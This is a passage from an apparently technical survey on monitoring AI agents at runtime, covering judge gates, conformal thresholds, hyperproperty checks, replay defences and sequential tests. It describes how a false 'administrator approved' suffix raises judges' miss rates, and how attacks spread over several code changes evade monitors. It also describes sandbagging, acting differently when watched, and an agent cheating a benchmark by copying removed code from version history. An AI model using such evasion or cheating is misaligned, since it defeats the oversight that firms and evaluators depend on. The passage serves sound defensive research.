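Reducing misses from 20% to 5% is hard because the gate has already blocked everything that looks suspicious. The remaining violations have no attachments, like most compliant emails.

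Ray's theorem implies that no rule, combination of models or extra software can beat the frontier while using the same information. The information that counts is what the rule receives. A gate that receives only a judge's score can't beat the frontier for that score, but a better judge might get more out of the same email. Adding information can never make the frontier worse, although a particular judge may use it badly.

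The theorem applies to a single decision and assumes that the gate doesn't affect which actions the agent proposes. But blocking an email may change what the assistant does next, which a later section covers.

### A comparison of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers as judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Ray labeled the 97 user tasks as compliant and the 35 goals of planted instructions as violating. Most of the judges were general-purpose models that Ray asked for a risk score from 0 to 100.

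He compared them by AUC, the probability that a random violating item gets a higher score than a random compliant one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models weren't consistently better. No judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model with an AUC of 0.81. The sample was too small to conclude that they were equally good, since detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the judges.

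A firm needs to know how many compliant emails it must block to keep misses below, say, 5%. AUC doesn't measure this because it averages over all thresholds. Three of Ray's judges had almost the same AUC but clearly different error rates at the strict thresholds that matter for safety.

These results probably understate what a judge can do with a full log. The judges saw only the text of an instruction, not where it came from, and the same instruction can be legitimate from a user and an attack from a web page. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. Any judge that isn't given the source must score 50% on these pairs. When given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7% and one with 3 billion scored 56.1%. One with 0.5 billion failed to use the source and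 gave both versions the same score every time.

False claims can also deceive a judge. Ray added a 16-token suffix to the violating instructions, claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of the eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B missed 23% of violations without the suffix and 80% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer violations with the suffix, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

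### A guarantee that may require blocking everything

Ray limits misses with conformal prediction, calibrating the threshold on violating actions instead of compliant ones. Suppose the firm has the judge's scores for 39 emails that broke R5 and wants to miss at most 5% of future violations. Since (39 + 1) × 0.05 = 2, the gate blocks every email that scores at or above the second-lowest of those 39 scores.

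With fewer than 19 violating examples, the calculation gives a number below 1, so no score on the list can be used as the threshold. Under the procedure, the firm then blocks every email. The guarantee still holds because no violation gets through.

In his comparison, Ray repeatedly split the 35 violations in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. With only 17 or 18 violations to set the threshold, all 23 judges had to block everything to meet a target of missing at most 5% of violations. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but also blocked 78% of compliant items. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true rate could have exceeded 20%.

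More examples would solve the first problem, but a useful gate also needs a judge that separates the two groups well. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, at the 10% target, a gate using the 0.5-billion-parameter judge blocked every compliant call. With the 3-billion-parameter judge it blocked 58% of them, and with the 7-billion-parameter judge 3%, though the guarantee was the same for all three.

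The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the recorded ones. An attacker can break this assumption by adding a sentence about an administrator's approval, and a threshold chosen from ordinary violations then provides no guarantee. Ray shows how to choose a stricter threshold that allows for such attacks, but the firm must first know the largest increase in the miss rate that any attack could cause. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on that increase.

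### How errors add up

Even a low false-alarm rate per step can make a false alarm likely over a whole run. If the rate is 1% per step and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 compliant steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Errors often aren't independent. A judge might mistake a supplier's name for a customer's and raise an alarm on every email to that supplier. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the false alarms could all occur in the same 1% of runs, or every run of 100 steps could have exactly one. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. This is called the *union bound*. To guarantee that at most 5% of 100-step runs have a false alarm, the firm therefore needs a rate of at most 0.05% per step.

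Misses accumulate more slowly when violations are rare. Suppose one email in a thousand breaks R5 and the judge misses 20% of violations. With independent errors, the probability that a run of 100 emails contains a missed violation is about 2%. An attacker can raise this probability by making the assistant attempt violations repeatedly. If all 100 emails disclose personal data, the judge will almost certainly miss at least one.

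The union bound also extends Ray's guarantee to whole runs. To keep the probability of missing a violation over 100 steps to at most 5%, the gate must miss at most 0.05% of violations at each step. The steps don't have to be independent, but the firm now needs at least 1,999 violating examples. With fewer, the gate must block every email.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids this. With 99 recorded runs and a 5% target, the firm can choose the highest threshold that would have let a violation through in at most four of them. This requires the runs to be exchangeable and somebody to label every violation in them. If no more than four of the recorded runs contain any violations, the gate can meet the target without ever blocking anything, because the target covers all runs and most wouldn't have leaked personal data anyway.

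Adding a second judge can reduce missed violations but may block more compliant emails. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and falsely block 5% of compliant emails, and the gate blocks an email if either judge objects. The gate misses only 1% of violations if the judges' misses are independent, but still 10% if both overlook the same ones. It falsely blocks between 5% and 10% of compliant emails. Two judges based on similar models may well make the same mistakes, so multiplying their miss rates could give the firm too low an estimate of the gate's miss rate.

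### Carrying uncertainty through a rule

A rule often depends on several facts, and a judge's answer may be only one of them. For example, whether an attachment discloses personal data may also depend on which files the assistant used to create it and whether a redaction tool worked. One approach is to mark uncertain answers as provisional. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a component whose answer is uncertain can't produce a definite refusal.

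A monitor can also calculate with probabilities directly. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write policies in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Their monitor computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the gate blocks an action if the bound reaches a limit the firm sets.

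In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. There is a 90% chance that A contains sensitive data and a 20% chance that B does. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The monitor can find the worst case in two steps:

1. The redacted version of A is sensitive only if A was sensitive *and* the tool failed. The probability of both is at most the smaller of the two, which is 10%.
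2. The combined file is sensitive if the redacted version *or* B is sensitive. The probability of this is at most 10% + 20% = 30%.

If the three facts were independent, the risk would be 27.2%. With a limit of 30%, the gate would allow the file under independence, but it blocks the file because the worst case exceeds the limit. A simpler monitor that first rounds each probability to yes or no would treat A as sensitive, the redaction as successful and B as harmless, so it would compute a risk of zero.

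Assuming independence can cause much larger errors. Suppose the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, and each run has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that both runs fail is 1%. But if the tool fails because it can't recognise a certain type of account number, it will fail both times, and the probability remains 10%.

#### Calculating the bound quickly

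For more complicated rules, the exact worst case is the highest risk under any joint distribution consistent with the known probabilities. Finding it means solving a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts. With 30 facts, the program has more than a billion variables.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues make this manageable by tracking only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They first split up the rules so that each derived fact depends on at most two others. The monitor then solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software can handle, whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of facts. The program considers every set of single and pairwise probabilities that a joint distribution could produce, but it may also consider some that no joint distribution could. The bound can therefore be too high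 but never too low, as long as the input probabilities are right.

#### Results and limits

They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the InterCode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. The first of these results, with a limit of 20%, are typical:

| Method on InterCode | Risky runs blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise bound | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier system that allows for correlations | 100% | 97.9% |
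| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% |
| Rounding each fact to yes or no | 71.6% | 98.6% |

The pairwise bound took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for Praline. On ATBench it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 7.2 for Praline. It was slower than Praline on a third set of tasks, about information leaks in cryptographic software.

Here, a run counts as "risky" if its exact worst-case risk is above the limit, even if no data leaked. The scoring therefore penalizes the independence method for every correlation it ignores, whether or not the correlation is real. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out cases with more than 12 facts and rules because they couldn't compute the exact answer for those. The results show that the approximation is close to the worst case for small problems, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

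On long runs, the bound may become useless. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%. The firm can lower the bound if it knows how the facts are related. For example, files from the same folder may tend to be sensitive together, which makes it less likely that at least one of them is. In a version of the InterCode test where all the files were known to be positively correlated, 98.2% of the new method's blocks were justified at the 20% limit, compared with 60.6% for the simulation that assumes independence.

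The monitor also needs a rule for what each tool does to sensitive data. The rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but much harder for a script that the agent has just written.

Someone has to measure the error rates. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes on 100 test files, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and the monitor should use that figure instead of zero. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change these rates, but this may not hold for a judge that reads text from web pages. In Ray's test, one added suffix more than tripled Gemma-2-9B's miss rate, so a bound calculated from the original rate would have been far too low.

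## Which requirements cannot be checked on a single run?

Suppose customer A asks the payments assistant whether to pay a supplier, who is also a customer of the firm, today, and the assistant recommends waiting until tomorrow. The assistant has broken R6 if it recommended waiting because it saw that the supplier's account was overdrawn, but has kept R6 if it would have given the same advice whatever the supplier's records contained. The reply is the same in both cases, so a better judge of the reply doesn't help. Checking R6 requires knowing what the assistant would have said if the supplier's records had been different.

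The firm can show this with a second run by copying the session, replacing the overdrawn account with a healthy one, and asking A's question again. If the assistant never varies its answers at random and now recommends paying today, the two runs together prove a violation.

### Requirements on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named and formalized such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. A property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all runs the system can produce is one of those sets. "The average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast. R6 is a form of *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider sees.

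For some hyperproperties, a fixed number of runs is enough to prove any violation. In a *k-safety* hyperproperty, every violation shows up in at most *k* finite prefixes, and no further events or runs can undo it. Ordinary safety properties are the case *k* = 1. For an assistant that doesn't act randomly, R6 is a 2-safety hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give an example for larger *k*, in which a system splits a secret into *k* shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs. If there are five shares and each run reveals one, it takes five runs to prove a violation.

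They prove that a *k*-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. So if every log entry pairs a step of A's session with a step of the altered copy, a monitor can check R6 much as it checks R1, but obtaining the second run is difficult.

Xu lists several other requirements that compare two runs. A model is sycophantic if its verdict on a claim changes with the opinion the user has expressed. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills may lack them or may be underperforming on purpose, and only a run with different incentives can show which. Identifying a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching also requires comparing runs. A transcript may contain clues, such as a remark that the task looks like a test, but a model can make that remark and still behave as it would in deployment.

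### What a growing set of runs can settle

A monitor for a hyperproperty can gain evidence both when existing runs get longer and when new runs begin. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) extend the definition of monitorability to this setting and prove that no finite set of runs can confirm a requirement on all runs unless the requirement is trivially true. A monitor for R6 can therefore find a violation but never confirm that R6 holds, because the next pair of runs might violate it.

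Requirements that combine "for all" with "there exists" are even harder to monitor. Suppose the firm wants to hide fraud investigations from the customers concerned. For every session with a customer under investigation, there must be a possible session that looks the same to the customer but involves no investigation. The monitor can't report a violation when a session has no match so far, because a match could still occur. It also can't report that the requirement is satisfied, because the next session might have no match.

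Chalupa and colleagues solve this by constructing runs instead of waiting for them. The firm writes a program that lists everything a customer could see in a session with no investigation. The list may include extra entries, but it must not omit any possibility. If a session matches nothing on the list, the monitor can report a violation.

### Permitted actions that break a rule together

Most guards for AI agents check one action at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sequence of permitted actions can still break a rule. In some cases, the guard only needs to keep a record of earlier actions to catch this. Suppose the payments assistant may pay up to €1,000 at a time and €2,000 a day. Three €900 payments in one day are each within the first limit but together exceed the second, and a monitor that keeps a running total will detect this.

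Pandey and colleagues tested a case of this kind with an agent based on the open model Qwen3-30B. The agent handled a calendar whose owner had consented to only limited total disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each individual disclosure was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that tracked total disclosure, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 compliant control runs.

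A longer memory doesn't help with the other main example, a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. The assistant offers slot 10 when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so neither offer breaks a rule by itself, and only comparing the two runs shows that the offer depends on why the user is busy.

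They prove that a monitor which reads single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Any run agrees with itself, so a system that could produce only that run would satisfy the requirement, and an alarm would be false for that system. The monitor must therefore accept every run, including those of assistants that leak.

Nine language models each judged the scheduling example in 30 trials. When they saw one action at a time, eight never blocked an action in the example. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 trials that had no leak. All nine blocked an openly forbidden email every time. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

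Pandey and colleagues conclude that a firm has three ways to detect such leaks. It can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every reply after the assistant has opened another customer's file. It can audit the assistant offline with altered records, or it can compare runs during deployment. Judging by the published designs, none of the six guard systems they surveyed compares runs. A firm could also avoid the problem by having the assistant write its reply without access to the other customer's file, but this would require an extra run, and the reply would lose anything useful the file would have added.

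### How accurate a monitor can be with one run

The proof rules out a monitor with no false alarms, but one with some false alarms may still do much better than guessing. Suppose A asks for the delivery address on file and the assistant answers "O+". This is a blood group, so it probably comes from the wrong record. This isn't certain, because a clerk could have typed A's blood group into the address field, and a compliant assistant would then give the same answer.

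How well a monitor can distinguish compliant runs from leaking ones depends on how often each kind of run produces each observation. A monitor's balanced accuracy is its average success rate on the two kinds of run. By the bound in the first section, it is at most ½ plus half the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in compliant and leaking runs. The limit is 50% at distance 0, 70% at 0.4, and 100% at 1. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the observations that are more likely in compliant runs.

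Xu warns against confusing this statistical limit with the logical impossibility, which is that for any single reply, there is a compliant system and a leaking system that could both have produced it. That holds however far apart the two systems' distributions are. The statistical limit concerns two particular distributions, and a monitor may still be quite useful for telling them apart.

### Nine language models as monitors

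Testing monitors against the limit requires knowing the distance exactly. Xu built 40 scenarios in which a user asks a shared service for a personal detail and the assistant states a value. Each kind of detail has a pool of four interchangeable values. The program draws two and uses a coin toss to assign one to the user and the other to another customer. A compliant reply states the user's value, and a leak states the other customer's. Because of the coin toss, both kinds of reply have the same distribution, so the distance is 0.

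Xu increased the distance to exactly λ by taking the leaked value from the pool for a different kind of detail in a fraction λ of cases. This produces replies that give "O+" as an address.

The nine models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. At distance 0 they scored about 50%, which is the best any model could do. At distance 1, the case from the first section, they averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%. A twenty-line program that only checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%. Larger or more capable models weren't clearly better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

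Much of the shortfall arose because the models had not been told what to check. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the requested detail, average accuracy at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models tested with and without it. The instruction made no difference at distance 0, as the theory requires.

The distance can also overstate what a realistic monitor could achieve. In another version, Xu's program designated one value from the correct pool, and leaks always contained that value. The distance was again 1, but a monitor could exploit this only if it had the designated value. The models scored 49.8%.

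In an earlier version of the benchmark, a monitor could beat chance by treating large values as suspect, because the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked. Two leading language models missed this flaw when they checked the benchmark, and approved all 40 scenarios as undecidable from a single reply. Several of Xu's early findings disappeared after the flaw was fixed.

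### Imagined and executed second runs

A language model acting as the monitor could try to imagine a second run instead of being given one. Xu compared this with giving the monitor either an actual second run, in which the other customer's data had been changed, or the user's correct value from the database. Xu tested each version with and without an explicit rule to compare the values and block the reply if they differed.

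| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined run was useless because the models had no information about what the other run would contain. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had already been given, and then almost always approved the reply. When they made up a different value, the rule required them to block the reply, but they did so only 15% of the time. They were also allowed to answer that the case was impossible to verify, which was correct, but did so in only 12.6% of cases.

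Executing a second run also helped monitors when the replies came from a real fault. Xu reproduced a known bug that could make a production language-model server send one customer data cached for another. Monitors scored 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule.

But a monitor that works for one requirement may fail on another. With two runs and the rule, the average on sycophancy was 83.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored only 50%, though it had scored in the high nineties on leaks between customers. When sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points, and the other five held steady or improved. A firm would need to test its monitor on the requirement and session lengths it cares about.

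### When the assistant's answers vary at random

A language model may give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed any records, so a different answer in the second run no longer proves a leak.

Randomness also affects what R6 should mean. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a requirement that concerns only which outputs are possible. But if it chooses each of the three options with probability ⅓, its output equals the secret two thirds of the time. For a random assistant, R6 should therefore require each reply to have the same *probability* whatever the other customer's records contain. Clarkson and Schneider call this requirement probabilistic noninterference.

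If every reply is possible in both conditions, chance could have produced any result, so no finite number of runs can prove that the probabilities differ. The firm can only collect statistical evidence. Xu shows that detecting a difference of size ε with a fixed error rate takes on the order of 1/ε² replays in each condition, even if there are only two possible replies. A difference ten times smaller therefore needs a hundred times as many replays, as with the hidden modes in the third section.

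Suppose the assistant recommends waiting in 50% of runs when the supplier's account is healthy and in 60% when it is overdrawn. If the firm runs each condition once, the two replies differ with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50%. Without a leak, both rates would be 50%, and the replies would still differ with probability 50%. The firm therefore can't tell whether there is a leak by checking whether one pair of replies differs.

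With 770 replays in each condition, the firm can raise an alarm if the observed frequencies differ by more than five percentage points. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%, and the missed-alarm rate is about 2.5% if the true difference is ten points. If the true difference is one point, the firm needs 77,000 replays in each condition for the same error rates. That may be feasible in an audit before a new version goes live, but not while a customer waits for a reply.

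Far fewer replays are enough if only the wording is random. In another of Xu's experiments, the assistant rephrased its replies freely, but the leaked value depended only on the other customer's value, which was one of four. A monitor that compares the stated values across *k* replays misses a leak only if all *k* use the same value. The probability of this is 4¹⁻ᵏ, or 25% for two replays and 1.6% for four. With no false alarms, the ideal balanced accuracy is 87.5% for two replays and 99.2% for four, and the models achieved 88.4% and 99.3%.

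### Comparing one field or the whole reply

That monitor worked because the part of the reply to compare was known. Xu then added an incidental detail that could also leak. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in the incidental detail, and they flagged 0.9% of clean replies. Monitors that checked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the incidental detail but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

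To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a reply has 20 parts, a leak is equally likely to affect any one of them, and each part has a 10% chance of differing between two replays by chance alone. The monitor raises an alarm if any part it compares differs.

| Parts compared | False alarms | Leaks caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 52% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 100% | 56% |

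No choice of parts gets much above 59%. If each part differs by chance only 1% of the time, comparing all 20 gives 91%. The firm therefore gains more by reducing chance differences than by choosing which parts to compare. It could, for example, compare the amounts, dates and recommendations in each reply instead of the wording.

More replays can separate chance differences from real ones, but when whole replies are compared, the number of replays needed grows with the number of possible replies. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred replays if there are only two possible replies. For a million possible replies, the formula that Xu cites gives roughly 100,000 replays, up to a constant factor.

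The definition of a relevant difference also matters in an audit. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the scheduling leak and at first found a stable difference between the two conditions. But the model had offered the same slots in both, and their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one. When they compared the slots instead, they found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

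### Judging many recorded runs together

A firm can also compare runs it has already recorded. Stein, Brown and colleagues argue in *Detecting Safety Violations across Many Agent Traces* (2026) that judges reading one run at a time miss failures spread over several. According to Xu, Stein and Brown's team combines evidence from sets of 10 to 600 runs to detect both abuse distributed across runs and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

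Comparing recorded runs takes fewer resources than replaying them, but two recorded runs usually differ in more than one way. If the assistant gives two customers different advice, the cause may be another customer's data or a difference between their own invoices. A replay changes only the records in question, so a persistent difference in the advice has a clearer cause. Recorded runs are better for finding suspicious behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

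*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. The tool uses a language model to summarise each action, leaving out task details, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights regions where one group of runs has more actions than the others. A person then decides whether the unusual actions are a problem.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project, the tool highlighted a group of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 found the removed code in the project's version history and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers deleted the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A judge that sees one action at a time can easily miss this kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, and it described reading the history as "a routine investigation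 step" until they gave it a report of the exploit.

Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of cheating after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The method relies on differences between groups, so cheating that is equally common in every group wouldn't stand out.

Language models also detect cheating better when they can compare runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 synthetic coding runs, 249 of which contained no cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. The score penalises both missed cheating and false accusations. Models also identified the type of cheating better when a larger share of the group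 was free of cheating.

Human reviewers had labelled these runs one by one, so the evidence was already in each run. Seeing the runs together helped the models recognise it. With R6, a single reply may contain no evidence, and a group of unrelated sessions may not contain any either.

Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough either. Xu cites Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who studied attacks that an agent spreads over several changes to a codebase. Monitors given more of the accumulated history were still easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious connections between the changes cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

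### Replaying an agent whose actions have real effects

Replaying a conversation is harmless, but replaying the payments assistant could send a second payment. The replay therefore has to run in a copy of the environment or stop before its actions take effect. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach to defend against planted instructions. Whenever a tool returns a result, the system saves the agent's state and reruns the agent's next decision with altered versions of the user's request and the returned text. It reuses recorded tool results and never carries out the replayed actions. If the proposed action depends on instructions in the returned text, the system removes those instructions and lets the agent continue.

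In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the system raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of benign cases, depending on the model. The same technique could test R6 by changing another customer's record instead of an email. However, recorded results cover only the calls that the original run made. If the replayed assistant looks up a different invoice, the firm needs a working copy of the database to supply the result.

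In a long replay, a random difference at step 3 can also lead to a completely different run by step 20, even if the altered record did not cause it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving each replay the original run's history and comparing only the next tool call. For R6, however, if the supplier's record already influenced the assistant's plan at step 3, both versions of step 20 would start from that plan, and comparing them may show no difference. The firm would have to compare step 3 too.

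He and colleagues also found that requiring identical tool calls was too strict, because the model varies its wording. Their system instead checks whether the calls have the same purpose and looks for suspicious changes to the arguments. The system roughly doubles the agent's token use. It stopped every attack in a fixed test set, but attackers who knew the defence and could optimise against it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5.

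A replay may also fail to reproduce the behaviour that the firm wants to test. A leak that depends on one unusual entry in the supplier's file won't show up if the firm changes a different entry. Xu also points out that a system that recognises a replay can behave well until the replay ends. This is especially a problem when the firm wants to know whether its assistant behaves differently under observation, because the assistant must then believe during the altered run that nobody is watching.

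## How can evidence be tested while the agent is still running?

Suppose the firm runs a checker that reads every step of the payments assistant and flags steps that look suspicious. It flags 5% of steps in healthy runs and 20% in failing runs, in which the assistant follows an attacker's instructions from the start. Flags at different steps are independent. A single flag is weak evidence of failure, since a healthy run of 100 steps has five on average, but a run with many more flags than that probably isn't healthy. The firm wants to stop failing runs early, so it looks at the evidence after every step, but an ordinary statistical test doesn't account for these repeated checks.

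### Why repeated p-values mislead

The p-value is the probability that a healthy run of the same length would contain at least as many flags. For three flags in ten steps, it is 1.2%. If the monitor checks the p-value once, at a step chosen in advance, and raises an alarm when it is below 5%, at most 5% of healthy runs cause a false alarm. If it checks after every step, each check is another chance for a healthy run's p-value to fall below 5% by luck. In this example, 11% of healthy runs cause a false alarm within 50 steps and 15% within 100.

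The rate keeps rising after that. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that under most common tests, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value drops below 5% is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that statisticians have warned against this mistake since the 1940s, yet 56% of the psychologists in one large survey admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

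Teams that monitor AI products often check whether a language-model judge still agrees with human labels by rerunning a standard test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluated this method on simulated streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another, while a test designed for continuous checking raised one in 3% of streams.

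### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows the data to be checked after every observation. The evidence starts at 1 and is the probability of the observations in a failing run divided by their probability in a healthy one. A flag has a probability of 20% in a failing run and 5% in a healthy one, so it multiplies the evidence by 4. A clean step has a probability of 80% in a failing run and 95% in a healthy one, so it multiplies the evidence by about 0.84.

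| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | flag | clean | clean | flag | clean | flag |
| Evidence | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 38.2 |

To keep both kinds of error within 5%, the test can raise an alarm when the evidence reaches 20 and declare the run healthy when it falls to 1/20. This run sets off the alarm at step 6, while a run without any flags is cleared by step 18. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

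Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, which makes it easy to estimate the average time to an alarm. A flag adds 1.386 to the logarithm of the evidence and a clean step subtracts 0.172. In a failing run the average gain per step is 0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.172, or about 0.14. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a failing run needs roughly 3.0 / 0.14, or 21 steps, to reach 20. The true average is about 25, because the last flag usually carries the evidence well past 20.

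Wald's test ends once the evidence reaches either threshold. That doesn't suit an agent that may look healthy for 18 steps and then open a hostile web page, because the test may already have ended by then. Ramdas and colleagues describe a newer family of tests that drop the lower threshold and let the observer continue, pause or stop at any time and for any reason. The monitor by Kiefer and Sistla that never gives a verdict on most good runs works similarly.

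### Betting against the hypothesis

A test tries to refute a *null hypothesis*, which here is that the run is healthy. A gambler could bet against this hypothesis, starting with €1 and staking all the money at each step. The money is multiplied by 4 if the checker raises a flag and by about 0.842 if it doesn't. In a healthy run, the checker has a 5% chance of raising a flag at each step, so the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 1 and the bet is fair. The gambler's money is then a *test martingale*, a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value if the null hypothesis is true.

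Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a test martingale reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let the gambler stop playing as soon as the money reaches 1/α, or after *n* steps if that comes first.
2. Every bet is fair, and stopping only replaces later bets with no bet, so the expected amount of money at the end is still 1.
3. Let *p* be the probability that the money reaches 1/α within *n* steps. In those runs the gambler ends with at least 1/α, and in all others with at least 0. The expected amount is therefore at least *p*/α.
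4. Since the expected amount is 1, *p*/α is at most 1, so *p* is at most α.

This holds for every *n*, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α. The same bound applies at any stopping time, because a run whose evidence is 1/α or more when the operator stops watching has reached 1/α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the result with a series of fair bets, where the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

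For α = 5% the threshold is 20. The actual false-alarm rate in the example is about 3%, again because the evidence usually jumps past the threshold.

Healthy runs may not all have the same flag rate, so a realistic null hypothesis, such as "the chance of a flag is at most 5% at every step", covers many distributions. An *e-process* extends the idea to this case, as a non-negative quantity whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Ville's bound still applies, because its proof requires only that the expected value is at most 1. The gambler's money is an e-process for this wider hypothesis, since a lower flag rate only makes the bets worse.

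The flags don't have to be independent either, but the 5% limit must hold at each step *given everything that has happened before it*. A checker that keeps making the same mistake, like the judge that confused a supplier's name with a customer's, breaks this condition. It takes only three flags in a row to multiply the evidence by 64.

### E-valuator

A firm rarely knows that its checker flags 5% of healthy steps and 20% of failing ones. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a method, first released in December 2025, that learns the evidence from recorded runs. Their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so an alarm means that it will probably end in a wrong answer. The raw material is a score that another model, the verifier, gives the run after each step. The method works as follows:

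1. The developer collects runs with their scores, labels each one as successful or failed, and splits them into two halves.
2. Using the first half, the method trains a separate classifier for each step. The classifier for step 3, for example, estimates the probability of failure from the first three scores.
3. It converts this probability into evidence by dividing the odds of failure by the odds before the run began. If 20% of recorded runs fail, the initial odds are 1 to 4. If the classifier puts the probability of failure at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and the evidence is 4.
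4. It computes the evidence for the successful runs in the second half, notes the highest value each run reached, and uses these values to choose the alarm threshold.
5. During a new run, it raises an alarm when the evidence first exceeds the threshold.

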